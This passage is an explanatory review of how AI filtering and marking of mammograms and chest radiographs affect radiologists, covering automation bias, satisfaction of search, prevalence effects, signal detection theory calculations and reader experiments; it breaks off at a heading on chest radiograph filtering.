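# Automation bias and satisfaction of search when radiologists read AI-flagged studies

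## How AI filters and marks the images radiologists read

Radiologists read medical images, such as mammograms (breast X-rays) and chest X-rays, and decide whether anything in them needs follow-up. Some hospitals and screening programmes now run artificial intelligence (AI) software on the images first. Depending on the product, the software either removes the examinations it rates as normal, so that radiologists read only the rest, or marks suspicious areas on the images radiologists read. The software sometimes flags healthy tissue or misses disease.

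Filtering and marking images with AI raises two safety questions. The first is whether radiologists perform worse, either immediately or over years, when they read only the examinations that software has flagged. The second is whether the software's marks and scores lead them to overlook abnormalities that the software also missed.

Radiologists call one patient's imaging examination a study and the person who interprets it a reader. A flagged study is one the software rates as possibly abnormal, though it may well be normal. In breast screening, nearly all flagged studies come from women without cancer.

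### Reading without AI

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a screening mammogram every three years. Its 2024 guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires double reading, in which two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each interpret the study and record an opinion. Readers should have earlier mammograms for comparison. A service can let the second reader work blind, without knowing the first reader's decision, and the guidance cites evidence that this finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

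When the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates. Some services that call back too many women also arbitrate when both readers report an abnormality. This can spare women unnecessary tests, but it cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed, because the arbitrator never sees that study.

Most women then return to routine screening. The others come back for further imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Researchers call this recall, though NHS staff also use "routine recall" for the ordinary invitation three years later. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is an interval cancer, and programmes review these cases to learn what readers could have seen. Screening in the United States relies mainly on a single reader rather than double reading, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer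 screening*.

In European programmes that screen for breast cancer every two years, typically only 0.5% of studies show cancer (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). The NHS expects each reader to interpret at least 4,000 screening studies a year, which would include about twenty cancers at that rate.

Chest radiographs go through a simpler process. A radiologist or a reporting radiographer examines the image and writes a report for the doctor who requested it, though backlogs can delay the report. A suspicious finding usually leads to a CT scan. General practitioners mostly request these images to rule out lung cancer in people who are unlikely to have it, according to the *Committee discussion* of AI software for chest X-rays by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to adopt. A chest radiograph can also show more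 kinds of abnormality than a mammogram, such as a lung nodule, fluid around the lung, a collapsed segment or an eroded rib, and several can appear at once.

### Four uses of the software

The mildest use changes only the order of the worklist. Software checks incoming studies for urgent conditions, such as bleeding inside the skull or a blood clot in the lung, and moves suspect ones up the queue or alerts a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, set limits on these products in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Such a product does not point to a location in the image, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so every study still gets its normal reading. In one hospital deployment cited in the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), the average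 wait for a report on scans showing a lung clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. The FDA also identifies a risk that alerts about some patients can push the images of others down the list.

In filtering, the service records a normal result for every study the software scores below a cut-off, and readers see only the rest. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a prospective study in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues enrolled 31,301 women. In one of the study's two screening strategies, they treated low-risk mammograms as normal, and two readers interpreted the others with AI support. In the filtering schemes that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software removed between 20% and 70% of studies. Some schemes also recall the women with the highest scores without involving a reader.

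The literature uses "triage" for reordering studies, for filtering them, and for deciding how many readers each one gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which used the third arrangement, every study had at least one reader, and the software's score determined whether it got a second. A claim that "AI triage" is safe is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone read the low-scoring studies.

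Prompts appear on the image while the reader works, as marks, boxes or heat maps, or as a score for the whole study. In the Federal Register (2020), the FDA defines this class of software as intended to direct the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may show an abnormality, not to replace a radiologist's review. Radiologists have worked with prompts since the late 1990s, when the products were called computer-aided detection (CAD). Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), writing for five radiology societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, explain that engineers specified by hand the shapes, sizes and textures CAD looked for, whereas current deep-learning systems derive such features from large collections of images. Some systems show their marks from the start, but in MASAI, readers first looked at the images without marks and then switched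 them on.

In the fourth use, the software acts as an independent second reader. A human reads the study without seeing the software's result. If the two agree, their shared result can be final, and if they disagree, a second human reads the study. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* compares two versions of this rule. In one, the software replaces the second human reader whenever it agrees with the first. In the other, it does so only when neither recommends recall, so a second human still reviews every proposed recall.

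Some studies combine these uses. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used the software first as an independent reader and then as a source of prompts. Neither the two ordinary readers nor the arbitrator could see the AI opinion. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the case, a panel of senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. Elías-Cabot and colleagues combined filtering with AI support, so their readers knew that the software had already set aside the low-risk cases.

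Marks are mainly meant to help catch more disease. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise for reducing mammography workload* quotes the developers of an early filtering model, who wanted fewer false alarms and less work, and who suggested that filtering and marking might complement each other.

### One abnormal study, with and without a reader

An AI miss occurs when, for example, a mammogram shows a small mass with spiky edges, a shape that suggests cancer, but the software rates the study as normal.

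If the AI filters out the images of a woman with cancer, she receives a normal result and no reader opens them. Nobody can correct the error, and readers' habits and biases play no part in it. The cancer is found when she notices a lump, at a later screening round, or by chance during other medical care.

Under prompting, the same study still appears on the reader's screen, but without a mark. A reader who spots the mass can recall the woman, and the software's error does no harm. A reader who misses it may have done so because the mass was too faint for them to catch even without the software, or because they took the missing mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. The final report looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison with readings of the same or similar studies without the software.

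Flagging a study helps a reader less than marking the mass does. If the software had flagged the study correctly, filtering would have sent it to a reader, who would still have had to find the mass and judge it suspicious.

### Three ways for readers to go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, against the evidence in the image. Brady and colleagues warn that fatigue and short staffing may make it worse. In one form, the reader acts on a wrong prompt. For example, the software draws a box around overlapping strands of normal breast tissue, and a reader who would otherwise have passed the study recalls the woman. In the other, the reader fails to act because no prompt appears. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a busy screening session in which the software finds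 nothing on a mammogram, and the radiologist signs it off as negative without a close look and misses a small mass. NICE's committee likewise worried that if software labels a chest X-ray normal with high confidence, the clinician may start with a preconceived idea and notice less.

Satisfaction of search occurs when a reader misses an abnormality because they have already found another in the same study. For example, a reader who reports fluid around the left lung on a chest radiograph may overlook a nodule in the right lung, even when no software is involved.

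The prevalence effect is the change in readers' errors when abnormal studies become rarer or more common. A reader who sees one cancer in 200 mammograms may dismiss a faint mass that the same reader would report in an experiment where half the mammograms show cancer. Researchers use test collections with this many cancers, called enriched test sets, because a test at the clinic's true rate would need thousands of studies to include even a few dozen cancers.

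Discussions of AI in radiology often confuse findings missed because of automation bias with those missed because of satisfaction of search. If the software marks nothing on a chest radiograph and the reader misses a nodule, satisfaction of search cannot be the cause, because there was no earlier finding. The cause could be automation bias, or the reader might have missed the nodule even without the software.

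Suppose the software correctly marks fluid around the left lung, and the reader misses an unmarked nodule on the right. Automation bias could explain the miss, because the reader may have taken the absence of a mark to mean the right lung was clear. Satisfaction of search could also explain it, because the reader may have searched less thoroughly after seeing the finding the software marked. The miss may also have had nothing to do with the software. An experiment on unmarked studies needs images whose only abnormality the software missed, while an experiment on unmarked second findings needs images with at least two abnormalities, only one of them marked. Because the two experiments test different situations, a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

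### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal studies that a reader or software calls abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal studies called normal. Both depend on the decision threshold, which is how suspicious an image must look before the reader or software calls it abnormal.

Imaging Technology News (2025) reported a comparison by Milch and colleagues that shows how the threshold affects sensitivity and specificity. A commercial system sorted screening mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk, and a cancer registry supplied the diagnoses made within a year. When only elevated risk counted as abnormal, the software had a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. Counting intermediate risk as well raised the sensitivity to 94.0%, but 41.8% of all women would then have been recalled. The radiologists' readings had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity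 of 93.3%. For 10,000 mammograms of which 50 show cancer, those rates give roughly the following counts.

| | Cancers called abnormal | Cancers called normal | Normal studies called abnormal | Normal studies called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 44 | 6 | 667 | 9,283 |
| Software, elevated risk only | 37 | 13 | 1,363 | 8,587 |
| Software, intermediate or elevated risk | 47 | 3 | 4,133 | 5,817 |

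With the stricter threshold, the software flags 1,400 studies, and 37 of them show cancer, about one in 38. With the looser threshold, it flags 4,180, and about one in 89 shows cancer. At either threshold, a flagged study is far more likely to be normal than abnormal, although filtering makes cancer more common among the studies that reach a reader.

According to the table, a service that removed every study below the stricter threshold would spare its radiologists 8,600 studies, but those studies would include 13 cancers. With the looser threshold, it would remove 5,820 studies, including three cancers. The radiologists might have missed some of these cancers anyway, since they called six of the 50 cancers normal themselves.

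Human readers also have thresholds, which vary from reader to reader. According to the NHS guidance, services that recall fewer than 2% of women are more likely to have low cancer detection rates. A reader can catch more cancers by recalling more women, so a rise in sensitivity alone is poor evidence that the reader has become better at telling cancer from normal tissue.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of normal studies wrongly called abnormal, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal study receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In one reader test cited by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, AI support raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, and sensitivity and specificity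 both went up, which a shift of threshold alone could not have produced. But the AUC does not measure where a reader sets the threshold in the clinic. Two readers with the same AUC can miss different numbers of cancers, and a reader can start to miss more cancers, with no change in AUC, by becoming more reluctant to recall patients.

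## What signal detection theory predicts when normal studies are removed

Filtering out normal studies raises prevalence, the share of studies on the reader's list that are abnormal. Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertainty, predicts how readers should respond based on how far prevalence rises and how strongly a reader's best threshold for calling a study abnormal depends on it.

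### How far prevalence rises

Let p be the prevalence before filtering, s the share of abnormal studies that the software keeps, and r the share of normal studies that it removes. Of all incoming studies, a fraction ps is abnormal and stays on the list, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) is normal and stays on the list. The prevalence on the filtered list, p′, is therefore

p′ = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − r))

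Filtering multiplies the odds, the number of abnormal studies per normal one, by s / (1 − r), where s is the fraction of abnormal studies the software keeps and r is the fraction of normal studies it removes. If the software keeps every abnormal study and removes half of the normal ones, the odds double, whatever they were at the start.

Cancer prevalence in breast screening starts so low that doubling it changes little. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, pointed this out in a 2025 editorial on an eye-tracking paper about AI-supported mammography. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes his figures that prevalence in North American screening is about 0.4% and that triaging half of the cases would raise it to only 0.8%. At 0.4%, 40 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer and 9,960 do not. Removing half of the healthy women's studies leaves 40 cancers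 among 5,020 studies, or 0.797%. The reader still reads about 124 normal studies for each cancer, compared with 249 before.

It is optimistic to assume that AI can halve the reading list without losing a cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes Wolfe as reasoning that the software in the eye-tracking paper could have flagged every cancer while clearing half of the normal mammograms. But that test set had only 75 cancers, and catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%.

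Half of the filtered list would be abnormal only if the software left equal numbers of normal and abnormal studies. This requires 1 − r = ps / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence, r is the fraction of normal studies removed, and s is the fraction of abnormal studies kept. At a prevalence of 0.4% and with no cancers lost, r is 99.6%, so the software would have to remove 9,920 of the 9,960 normal studies in every 10,000. Removing 70% of all studies, the most in any scheme that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, would raise a prevalence of 0.5% to only 1.7%, again with no cancers lost. An experiment in which half the mammograms show cancer is therefore a poor model of a filtered screening list.

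The reported prevalence of abnormalities on chest radiographs ranges from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. At 20%, software that removed three-quarters of the normal studies and no abnormal ones would produce a list that was half abnormal. At 1%, it would have to remove 99% of the normal studies to produce the same proportion.

### Where the best threshold lies

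Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain the basic model in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. The model uses a number to represent how suspicious each study looks to the reader. Normal studies scatter around a low value and abnormal ones around a higher value, but the two groups overlap, so some normal studies look more suspicious than some abnormal ones. In the most common version, both groups follow bell curves of equal width. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies this version to family doctors deciding whether to refer patients for suspected cancer.

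If the normal curve is centred at 0 and the width (one standard deviation) is 1, the abnormal curve is centred at d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the reader can tell the two groups apart. As Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, psychologists call d′ "sensitivity". Here it is called the separation, to avoid confusion with the medical term.

The reader's decision threshold is a point t on the same scale. Sensitivity is the part of the abnormal curve above t, and the false-positive rate is the part of the normal curve above t.

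To find the best t, consider a study with suspicion x. The odds that it is abnormal equal the odds on the whole list, p / (1 − p), times the likelihood ratio of x, which is how many times more often abnormal studies look that suspicious than normal ones do. Reporting the study is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. So the likelihood ratio has to be greater than

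β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of width 1, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting it equal to β and solving for x gives

t = d′/2 + ln(β) / d′

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a paper on decision-making in monkeys, gives the same rule for β, with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes, and credits it to Tanner and Swets, two founders of the theory. *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* notes that in mammography, prevalence and costs together determine the best point on a reader's ROC curve.

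In this invented example, a reader has a separation (d′) of 2 and a best threshold of 2.0 at a prevalence of 0.4%. These values give a β of about 7.4, which implies that one missed cancer counts as much as about 34 false alarms. Removing half of the normal studies halves β, so its logarithm falls by 0.69. Dividing that by d′ gives 0.35, so the threshold should fall from 2.0 to 1.65. The last row of the table applies the same relative weight of missed cancers and false alarms to a list that is half abnormal.

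| List | Prevalence | Best threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.4% | 2.00 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Half of the normal studies removed | 0.8% | 1.65 | 64% | 4.9% |
| Half of the list abnormal | 50% | −0.76 | 99.7% | 78% |

Real radiologists do better than this invented reader. In this model, the results of the radiologists in Milch and colleagues' comparison correspond to a separation of about 2.7. If their threshold was the best one for their list, halving the number of normal studies should raise their sensitivity from 88.6% to about 93% and their false-positive rate from 6.7% to about 11%. Prevalence affects better readers less because their evidence is clearer, so they rely less on prior expectation.

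### Fewer misses and more recalls

Signal detection theory predicts that readers of a filtered list will miss fewer of the cancers on it and recall a larger share of the healthy women. Experiments support the direction of this prediction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons and found that lower prevalence made people less willing to report a target but did not reliably change how well they told targets from non-targets.

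The size of the effect is less certain. Most of those comparisons were between a prevalence near 50% and one of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. Moving from 50% to 2% cuts the odds 49-fold, while Wolfe's example only doubles them. In the model, the threshold shifts by the same amount whenever the odds change by the same ratio, so a doubling matters even at very low prevalence. However, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly in proportion to the difference in percentage points. If that held below 1%, a rise from 0.4% to 0.8% would barely change the threshold.

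Filtering can also raise the recall rate sharply among the studies read while raising it only slightly across the whole programme. In the illustration, the reader of all 10,000 studies recalls 227 healthy women, and the reader of the filtered list recalls 245 from half as many studies. The recall rate among studies read more than doubles, from 2.5% to 5.4%, but the rate among everyone screened rises only from 2.5% to 2.7%.

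The programme's sensitivity also depends on the cancers that the software removes. If it removes none, the reader in the illustration finds 25 of the 40 cancers, compared with 20 without filtering. If it removes one cancer in ten, the total is 22, and if it removes one in five, the total is 19, which is worse than without filtering. This assumes that the removed cancers are as easy to see as the others. If they are mostly ones the reader would have missed anyway, removing them lowers sensitivity less.

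### The normal studies that remain

The software removes the studies it rates as most normal, so the remaining normal studies are not the random half that the calculation has assumed so far. Many of the removed studies would also look normal to a radiologist. The normal studies that remain are more likely to contain benign lumps or overlapping tissue that resembles a tumour.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the software ranks normal studies exactly as the reader does and removes the less suspicious half. The reader keeps the threshold at 2.0 and makes the same decision on every remaining image, so still finds the same 20 cancers and recalls the same 227 healthy women. But there are now 4,980 normal studies instead of 9,960, so specificity drops from 97.7% to 95.4%. The AUC also drops, from 0.92 to 0.85, because the removed studies were the easiest to distinguish from cancers. Anyone looking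 only at these figures would conclude that the reader had become worse.

If the software's ratings were unrelated to how suspicious normal studies looked to the reader, neither figure would change. Real software will fall somewhere in between. A fair test of whether filtering harms readers has to compare their decisions on the same flagged studies, read once on a filtered list and once among the normal studies the software would have removed.

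Whether readers should lower their thresholds at all also depends on the overlap between software and reader. In the extreme case, the list still contains every cancer and every normal study that looked suspicious enough to recall. An image that looks equally suspicious is then as likely to show cancer as it was before, and the best threshold remains 2.0. A reader who heard that prevalence had doubled and lowered the threshold to 1.65 would recall about 260 more healthy women to find five or so more cancers. That is roughly 50 for each cancer, although the original threshold implied that finding one cancer justified 34 such recalls. The full shift to 1.65 is right only if the software's reasons for removing normal studies are independent of what the reader sees.

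### The prevalence readers believe in

Readers cannot look up p for the list in front of them. They have an impression of it from training, memory and what colleagues tell them about the software. Wolfe raised this problem in his editorial. Half of the test cases in the eye-tracking paper were cancers, and he wanted to know whether the radiologists behaved as if prevalence were much higher than it would be in a clinic.

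A reader's wrong belief about prevalence can matter more than the filtering itself. Suppose the filtered list has a prevalence of 0.8%, but the reader in the illustration assumes that about 4% of AI-flagged studies show cancer. The formula then puts the threshold at 0.83, and the reader catches 88% of the cancers on the list and recalls a fifth of the healthy women. A reader who does not know that the software has removed any studies has no reason to move the threshold from 2.0, and gains nothing from the higher prevalence.

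Feedback would correct such beliefs, but radiologists get little of it. Wolfe notes that a patient whose cancer was missed may never return to the clinic, so nobody learns of the error. In the laboratory, Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts when people received feedback after every trial, perhaps because repeatedly hearing that "normal" was correct taught them how rare targets were. A change in apparent prevalence can also shift people's thresholds, even when the rate of real targets stays the same. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets to a simulated screening task made participants more willing to report a tumour, and false alarms almost tripled in one experiment.

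Under some conditions the shift may go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe tasks in which people sort single items into categories without feedback. When one category becomes rarer, people broaden it to include borderline items. If the reverse also holds, a list rich in suspicious studies could make a reader stricter about what counts as suspicious, and so miss more. Search experiments have not reliably shown this pattern, but deciding whether one marked spot is cancer resembles sorting more than searching, so this is worth testing on lists that also include prompts.

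### What the theory leaves out

A single suspicion score doesn't record which part of the image looked suspicious. A reader can recall a woman who has cancer because of a spot that is harmless, and Wolfe describes a separate family of methods that score each location. Readers also decide how long to keep looking. Caruso and colleagues use "quitting threshold" for the point at which a person stops searching, and distinguish it from the threshold for calling something a target. If readers search longer when they expect to find more, removing normal studies could help them notice cancers they would otherwise never have looked at. The formula for t does not include this benefit.

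The model also leaves out fatigue. It uses the same separation for the first study of the day and the last, though a tired reader may be worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites research in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, so fatigue is a practical concern. Removing normal studies shortens the list, which could leave readers fresher. It could also tire them more per study, since the quick, easy normals are gone, and a department may fill the saved time with other work.

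Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, transfers poorly to radiology. Wolfe points out that participants in those experiments watched for signals that soon vanished, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Signal detection theory also doesn't cover learning. Years of reading only flagged studies might sharpen a reader's judgement of difficult images or erode their sense of what ordinary tissue looks like, and either would change the separation between normal and abnormal studies.

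Finally, a flag carries information about the individual study, especially if the reader can see the score behind it. Jessie Gommers, who led the eye-tracking work, said in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. A reader who applies one threshold to the whole list ignores differences between studies that can be large. In the counts worked out from Milch and colleagues' comparison, about one in 38 studies with elevated risk showed cancer, but only about one in 280 with intermediate risk did, compared with one in 200 among all women screened. If the images looked equally suspicious, a reader who knew the score should be less willing to recall a woman from the intermediate group than one from an unfiltered list, even though the software had flagged her study.

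## Experiments that change the share of abnormal studies

### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect also appears in searches outside medicine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, see-through pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The false alarm rate was 0.03%.

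A stricter decision threshold explains much of this. *How one block of trials influences the next*, which reports a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, attributes the effect largely, but not entirely, to people becoming more reluctant to report a target. People also stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a motor habit, in which people who keep answering "absent" start to give that answer too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public at prevalences of 10% and 50%. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

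If filtering raises the share of abnormal studies on a radiologist's list and this only loosens their threshold for calling a study abnormal, false alarms will increase, but if it keeps them searching or attentive, it might reduce misses without adding false alarms.

### Readers at several prevalences

In 2003, Gur, Rockette and colleagues tested 14 readers on chest images at five prevalence levels. The share of images with a lung nodule ranged from 2% to 21%, and the shares with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or interstitial disease, which affects the tissue around the air sacs, covered similar ranges. The AUC did not change significantly at any level. Readers may still have changed their threshold for calling an image abnormal, which the AUC does not capture.

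*The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* reports the same group's later analysis of the readers' confidence ratings, which shifted in the opposite direction to the one signal detection theory predicts. As nodules became rarer, the average rating rose from 52.6 to 57.6 for images with a nodule and from 15.4 to 20.1 for images without one. The gap stayed at about 37 points, so the readers separated nodules from normal lungs as well as before, but they rated all the images as more suspicious.

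One possible reason is that people rate an image against the others they have just seen, so a faint nodule stands out more in a long run of clear lungs. This would resemble the sorting tasks that Caruso and colleagues describe, in which people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. The readers may also have given higher confidence ratings in the experiment without being any more willing to call a patient back.

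Experience may also affect the direction of the prevalence effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. Prevalence did not change how well either group told broken hips from intact ones. The evidence that the groups differ is weak (p = 0.04), but the experts' behaviour fits the theory, and experts are the better guide to how radiologists would behave.

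In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Both groups adjusted their thresholds to the prevalence only when the experimenters told them whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, radiologists may adapt to a filtered list slowly or incompletely.

These experiments all changed the true prevalence, but Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, changed only what the readers believed it to be. Twenty-two experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice, 15 of them abnormal. Before each reading, the researchers told them how many images were abnormal, sometimes falsely. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on the work, the researchers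 found no evidence that expectation affected the experts' skill in interpreting images.

The number of abnormal images that radiologists expected did affect how long they looked. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* compares viewing times from this experiment and a similar one by Reed's group. Radiologists who expected 9 abnormal images out of 30 averaged 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, and those who expected 22 averaged 17 to 18 seconds. So a radiologist who believes that a filtered list contains many abnormal studies may read it more slowly, which would reduce the time that filtering saves. But even the lowest figure that Reed's group gave, 30%, is about 60 times the rate of cancer in breast screening, and no screening list is likely to come near it.

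### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave false names and histories to 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, then inserted them into the screening workload of 14 breast radiologists at a working hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each inserted study had one reader, who learned that the patient was not real only on trying to file an abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted study as unusual before then.

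Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 studies in one session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%. The comparison left out any study that a radiologist had already read in the clinic.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six test readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So in most of the missed cases, the cancer can't have been impossible to see on the images. False alarms rose from 20% of the normal studies in the clinic to 27% in the test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

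A lower threshold doesn't seem to account for all of the improvement. In the equal-width model from the previous section, the clinic results correspond to a separation of about 1.4 between normal and abnormal studies. A reader with that separation who caught 88% of the cancers just by lowering the threshold would raise false alarms on about 42% of normal studies, but the test readers raised them on only 27%. With 50 studies of each kind, the difference could be chance. It could also mean that the radiologists searched more thoroughly when they kept finding cancers, as we would expect from Reed's viewing times.

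The clinic and laboratory readings differed in more than prevalence, which weakens the comparison. The laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment, read everything in one sitting, and made no decisions that affected patients. Evans and colleagues acknowledge these differences and explain why they could not avoid them. Radiologists would notice immediately if half the mammograms in a clinic showed cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal studies. Evans and colleagues also argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists thought they were reading for real patients.

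That argument is reasonable, and other evidence supports it. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, also compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. On average the radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. If simply being in an experiment made radiologists better, they should have performed better in the laboratory. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, because one is a miss rate and the other a measure of overall performance.

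### A list that was half cancer, with and without AI

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested the effects of both high cancer prevalence and AI prompts. They used 758 screening mammograms taken between 2010 and 2013 at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy over that time. The hospital's records showed what the original screening readers had decided.

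Three breast radiologists then read the whole set again, following the Swedish routine. Two of them read each study independently, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. Six weeks later they repeated the readings with a commercial product from the South Korean company Lunit. It scored each study from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious areas that scored at least 10. The researchers also divided studies into positive and negative at a cut-off of 40, which an earlier study had set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

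| | Cancers called positive (of 379) | Sensitivity | Healthy women called positive (of 379) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 61% | 6 | 98% |
| Half-cancer list, without AI | 307 | 81% | 124 | 67% |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 284 | 75% | 53 | 86% |
| Software alone | 261 | 69% | 15 | 96% |

The rows for human readers count recalls after discussion. The abstract gives the original specificity as 98% but misprints the count as 323 of 379; the paper's results give 373. The sensitivity of 61% looks low partly because the cancers include those that appeared up to two years after the mammogram.

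Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how much cancer was on the list and unconsciously became more willing to recall patients. Nobody had told them the proportion. However, two of the three readers also co-wrote the paper, and it doesn't report whether recalls became more frequent as the readings went on, which would directly test the explanation.

A lower threshold can explain only part of the change. In the equal-width model, the original readers' results correspond to a separation of about 2.4. A reader with that separation could have raised sensitivity to 81% by lowering the threshold, while recalling only about 23 of the 379 healthy women. The study radiologists recalled 124, and their results correspond to a separation of about 1.3. They were apparently both quicker to suspect cancer and worse at telling it from healthy tissue than the original readers.

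Several conditions of the experiment could explain this. The study radiologists could not look up a woman's biopsy history or reported symptoms, as the original readers could. They also had no earlier mammograms to compare, which makes it harder to dismiss a lump that has looked the same for years. They were different people from the original readers, and they knew that their decision to recall a woman would not affect her.

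The discussion stage also cleared few false alarms in the experiment without AI. In the original screening, at least one reader flagged 17 of the healthy women, and the discussion cleared 11 of them. In the experiment, the readers flagged 126 healthy women and the discussion cleared only two. A service that introduces filtering could monitor this, because a third reader or panel may be less likely to overrule a colleague when their own list also contains a higher share of suspicious studies.

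### How the prompts changed the readings

With AI, the radiologists' results were closer to those of the original readers. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women and 23 fewer women with cancer. The 23 is the net result of missing 39 cancers they had found without AI and finding 16 they had missed without it. Their sensitivity and specificity with AI were both between their own unaided results and those of the software alone.

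Nearly all changes to individual readings were from positive to negative. The first reader, a role shared by two radiologists, withdrew 66 of 321 positive readings and added two. The second reader withdrew 102 of 251 and added four. About a third of the withdrawn readings (57 of 168) were of women with cancer.

The radiologists mostly changed their minds about studies they had been unsure of. They had rated lesions from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the lesion looked definitely malignant. The first reader withdrew 30% of the positive readings rated 3 and the second withdrew 48%, but together they withdrew only one reading rated 5.

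The type of finding also mattered. The radiologists withdrew 46 of 202 readings with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, and 10 of those women had cancer. They withdrew only 17 of 215 readings with calcifications, small deposits of calcium, but most of those withdrawals were wrong, since 12 of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that mistaken reversals were more common for subtle signs such as distortion, but their counts show only that reversals overall were more common for such signs.

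It is hard to say how many of these changes the software caused, because the session with AI always came second and radiologists don't always agree with themselves when they read an image twice. Ordinary inconsistency should produce changes in both directions, but 168 went one way and six went the other. Greater general caution in the second session could have produced the same imbalance, so the experiment needed a group that read the studies twice without AI.

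The average time for a double reading fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 seconds with it. These times cover only the decision whether to flag the study, not the description of the finding. Familiarity with the images and the task may have contributed to the reduction. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI increased the reading time from 63 to 72 seconds.

Most clinics would see a different ratio of missed cancers to avoided false alarms. Among 758 women of whom half had cancer, missing 23 more cancers to avoid 71 false alarms is a bad result by most standards. In ordinary screening, where perhaps one woman in 200 has cancer, the same change in sensitivity and specificity would spare about 620 healthy women a recall for each additional cancer missed. Radiologists reading an ordinary list would also raise far fewer false alarms without the prompts, so the prompts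 could prevent fewer.

### Filtering chest radiographs on paper

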